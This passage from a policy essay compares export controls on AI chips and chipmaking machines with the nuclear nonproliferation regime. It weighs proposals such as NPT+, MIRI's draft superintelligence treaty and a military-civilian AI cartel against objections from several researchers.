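| Obsolescence | Bomb material lasts for millennia | Chips age within years | Easier if the aim is to stay ahead, harder if it is a fixed limit |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Much of the economy | Harder |
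| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy the material | Nobody can copy a chip from a file, but anyone can copy a model | Harder for models |
| What the restricted state receives | Civilian technology and a disarmament pledge | Nothing for China, chips for importing states | Harder with China |
| Security guarantees | Can replace a bomb | Protect allies but can't replace AI | Harder |
| Strength of the norm | Strong but under strain | Hardly any | Harder |

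The greatest advantage of an AI agreement is the small number of suppliers. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain relies on a few American chip designers, mainly Nvidia, and on three Korean and American companies that dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, has 48 member countries. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider an agreement more feasible when it needs fewer countries. The drawback is that each of these suppliers knows it can wreck the agreement on its own.

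AI equipment is visible when it is concentrated. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and suggests that satellite images and electricity supplies could help to check for hidden ones. But chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation, and a small share of world production can still be dangerous. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be enough to train several such models if anyone could gather the chips in one place.

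If suppliers let some chips reach a rival by mistake, the advantage fades as the chips become obsolete. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that obtains enough for a bomb can keep it indefinitely. Smuggled chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so the buyer has to find more. However, developers also learn to do more with the same chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a country keeps up with the new methods but gets no new chips and loses a fifth of its computing power to breakdowns in a year. Even at the lowest rate, its remaining chips can do what 2.4 times the original stock could have done a year earlier.

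Denying chips can therefore keep a rival behind the leaders for years without keeping it below any particular level of capability. That may be enough for a government concerned mainly with its military lead, but not for one that wants to stop a rival from ever having an AI system that can, for example, design a biological weapon. The NPT sets a fixed limit of this kind, since even a crude bomb decades behind the American ones makes a country a nuclear power.

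States give up more when they restrict a technology with civilian uses. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without making material for a bomb, whereas the chips that train a military AI system are also useful to banks, hospitals and online shops. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that a regime restricting chips would be difficult or impossible to build if the ones a modern economy depends on are also good enough for advanced AI. The supplier also loses a larger market, as ASML's sales to China show.

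Copying is a problem for agreements to withhold models, but not for those covering chips or machines. A stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium. A stolen model also needs chips, but Barnett notes that a few can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. Nobody has yet found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. An agreement to withhold models would therefore have to work from the start, because tightening the rules couldn't undo even one leak.

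The NPT offers the states it restricts some benefits in return, including nuclear fuel and technical help, which a member can lose if it cheats. Many of these states thought the benefits too small. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* recalls that an Argentine critic called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". China gets nothing for going without advanced chips, so the suppliers have nothing to withdraw if it evades the controls. An importing state such as the UAE could lose its supply of chips.

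A security guarantee works well as a substitute for a bomb because both deter an attack. Japan needs its own nuclear weapons less as long as it trusts the United States to defend it. The same guarantee gives Japan a reason to go along with American chip controls, but it can't replace what AI does for an economy, so a Gulf state with American protection still wants data centres. Washington also can't offer China a guarantee, because the United States is China's main military rival.

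The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons took decades to develop. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, calls it "powerful" in Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* and credits it alongside export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions. No such norm applies to AI, which nearly every government wants more of. An accident or attack that people blamed on AI might change that. But Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Countries have mostly given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their far more destructive bombs.

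Lamberth and Scharre also find that simple, complete bans have held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Something similar may be true of chipmaking machines. The Dutch refusal to send China any EUV machine appears to have held since 2019. But when the Netherlands restricted only certain models of immersion machine, Chinese factories bought far more of the next model down.

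The rows don't matter equally, so adding them up would be a mistake. As long as China can't make its own EUV machines, the small number of suppliers may outweigh most of the disadvantages. If China learns to make them, that advantage largely disappears, and the other advantages don't grow to replace it.

### The case for a nonproliferation regime

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call their version of the treaty for AI "NPT+". A few powers would keep the most advanced AI, stop it spreading further, and agree on norms for its use. They would also compensate the countries that went without, which might, for instance, use advanced models over the internet without possessing them.

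The paper finds that nonproliferation regimes tend to be much easier to set up than verified limits on what the leading powers themselves may develop. Export restrictions don't need the consent of the states they restrict, and powerful states like a regime that preserves their lead. Powerful states also have less to fear from a cheat, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did. Tracking goods as they cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a country does at home, and with only a few possible suppliers, it is easier to work out who broke the rules. But the paper doesn't claim that nonproliferation is the best way to govern AI. It says that verified limits on the leading powers would address more risks, and that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

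This case doesn't transfer neatly to the current controls. NPT+ would leave "nations like China or the US" free to build the AI infrastructure they want, just as the NPT recognises China as a nuclear power. The chip agreements, by contrast, are meant to restrain China, the second strongest AI power in the world, so the reassuring point about the tenth country doesn't apply to them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues identify three obstacles, and the chip controls have already run into all of them. One is that a regime erodes because excluded countries resent what they lose and companies in the supplier states want to sell to them. This pressure grows as the threat recedes, so a regime may need more upkeep when the danger is lower. That is how CoCom gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement after the Cold War. The lobbying by Nvidia and ASML fits this pattern, except that it began while Washington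 still thought the threat from China was growing.

Powerful states can also neglect the regime they lead, by supplying friends who break the rules or by no longer maintaining the rewards and threats that make others comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the nuclear regime worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy and protected states that complied. The H200 sales suggest that denying China chips isn't as central to US policy, where it competes with trade and Nvidia's revenue.

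The remaining obstacle is monitoring, which they expect to be harder for AI than for nuclear technology, except possibly for chips. They suggest keeping a continuous record of chips or fitting them with location trackers. Records alone might not be enough. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the smugglers used dummy servers to deceive the people doing the checks.

Even a regime that overcame these obstacles might not make AI safe. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and retaliate, an extra warhead added little, so they could agree to limits. AI might reach a similar point if researchers learn to make a broad class of systems safe and riskier designs offer only slightly more. But if every advance tempts developers to take new risks, limiting their number only delays an accident. Partial denial could even make an accident more likely, because a country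 with fewer chips and serious enemies may decide that it can't spare any computing power for safety.

### Could a coalition enforce one without everyone joining?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a nonproliferation agreement can work even if many countries stay out. Its researchers wrote a 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. They believe that building superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone, so a single country that ignored the treaty could defeat its purpose.

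The proposed agreement relies on controlling access to chips. Members would stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to nonmembers, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would also gather their own chips in monitored data centres so that outsiders couldn't rent them for forbidden work. Members' citizens and companies would have a duty not to assist banned research anywhere, which is meant to stop researchers from moving abroad to continue it.

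Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes. Those that stayed out would face bans on their AI services and other trade restrictions. If one of them moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or disabling the hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters, which would remove the advantage of joining, collecting chips and then leaving.

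The argument is strong for small countries but weak for China. MIRI says it would be "virtually impossible" for outsiders to make state-of-the-art AI chips if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country with a large chip industry, many of the world's AI researchers and nuclear weapons to deter anyone from seizing its hardware. The plan could therefore work without every country's agreement only if China joined.

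MIRI's nuclear examples are also less encouraging than it suggests. It cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how to deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea built the bomb despite severe sanctions. Sabotage and bombing have delayed Iran's nuclear program, but inspectors no longer know where all its enriched uranium is. If one superintelligent system could kill everyone, a record with even one failure would not be good enough.

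Members would also have to share the costs of monitoring everyone else. MIRI concedes that small countries may hesitate to join for this reason, and that companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside it. It expects large economies to pay for most of the early monitoring. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, warns that waiting would make monitoring harder, because once chips have spread to many small owners, governments may never be able to find them all. He recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large, trackable data centres.

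### Objections to the comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that treating AI like nuclear technology inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. A hospital's diagnostic software and a military drone do need different rules. But governments also have to decide whether ASML should service a Chinese chip factory, and rules for hospitals won't settle that.

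Lamberth and Scharre think an attempt to "bottle up" AI is unlikely to succeed because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. They point out that before the First World War, European governments restricted particular weapons and uses, such as poison gas and the bombing of undefended cities, but never tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. The comparison is fair for algorithms but weaker for the most advanced chips, because making them requires equipment that only one company produces, which was never true of engines. Lamberth and Scharre themselves list limits on computing hardware as one way to verify an agreement.

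Reciprocity is a more serious difficulty. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states keep arms control agreements mainly because they fear that others will respond to a violation in kind, and that an agreement's legal status makes little difference. Under an agreement to deny China chips, China promises no restraint in return, so the only reciprocity is among the suppliers. The Netherlands may hold back sales because Japan does, but if Japan started selling and the Netherlands responded in kind, this would hurt both countries' security and benefit China.

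Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, objects to nonproliferation as a defence against terrorists and criminals. As the cost of a given AI capability falls, keeping it from everyone would require more and more control over ordinary people's computers. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* instead proposes using "adaptation buffers", the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widespread. Society could use that time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or improving defences against disease.

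Her objection is weaker for states, which need far more computing power to compete at the frontier than a criminal needs to misuse an older model. But it suggests a more modest standard for chip agreements. If an agreement delays a rival by two years, its value depends partly on what the suppliers do in that time.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed because inspections of AI would expose so many other secrets, a problem their work on dual-use technology explains. They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, instead of restricting AI itself. Its members could require military systems to carry technical markers or to run on separate hardware and networks.

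The history of rockets offers an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos while space launchers stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Governments made those choices for practical reasons, not to help inspectors. Companies might cooperate with a similar scheme for AI to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets.

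The rocket example also shows the idea's weakness. Silos protected missiles from attack, so each side wanted them anyway. A marker that identifies military AI offers its owner no such protection, and a government planning to cheat would leave it off. The proposal would also do little to deny China anything, since it would work only if China belonged to the cartel.
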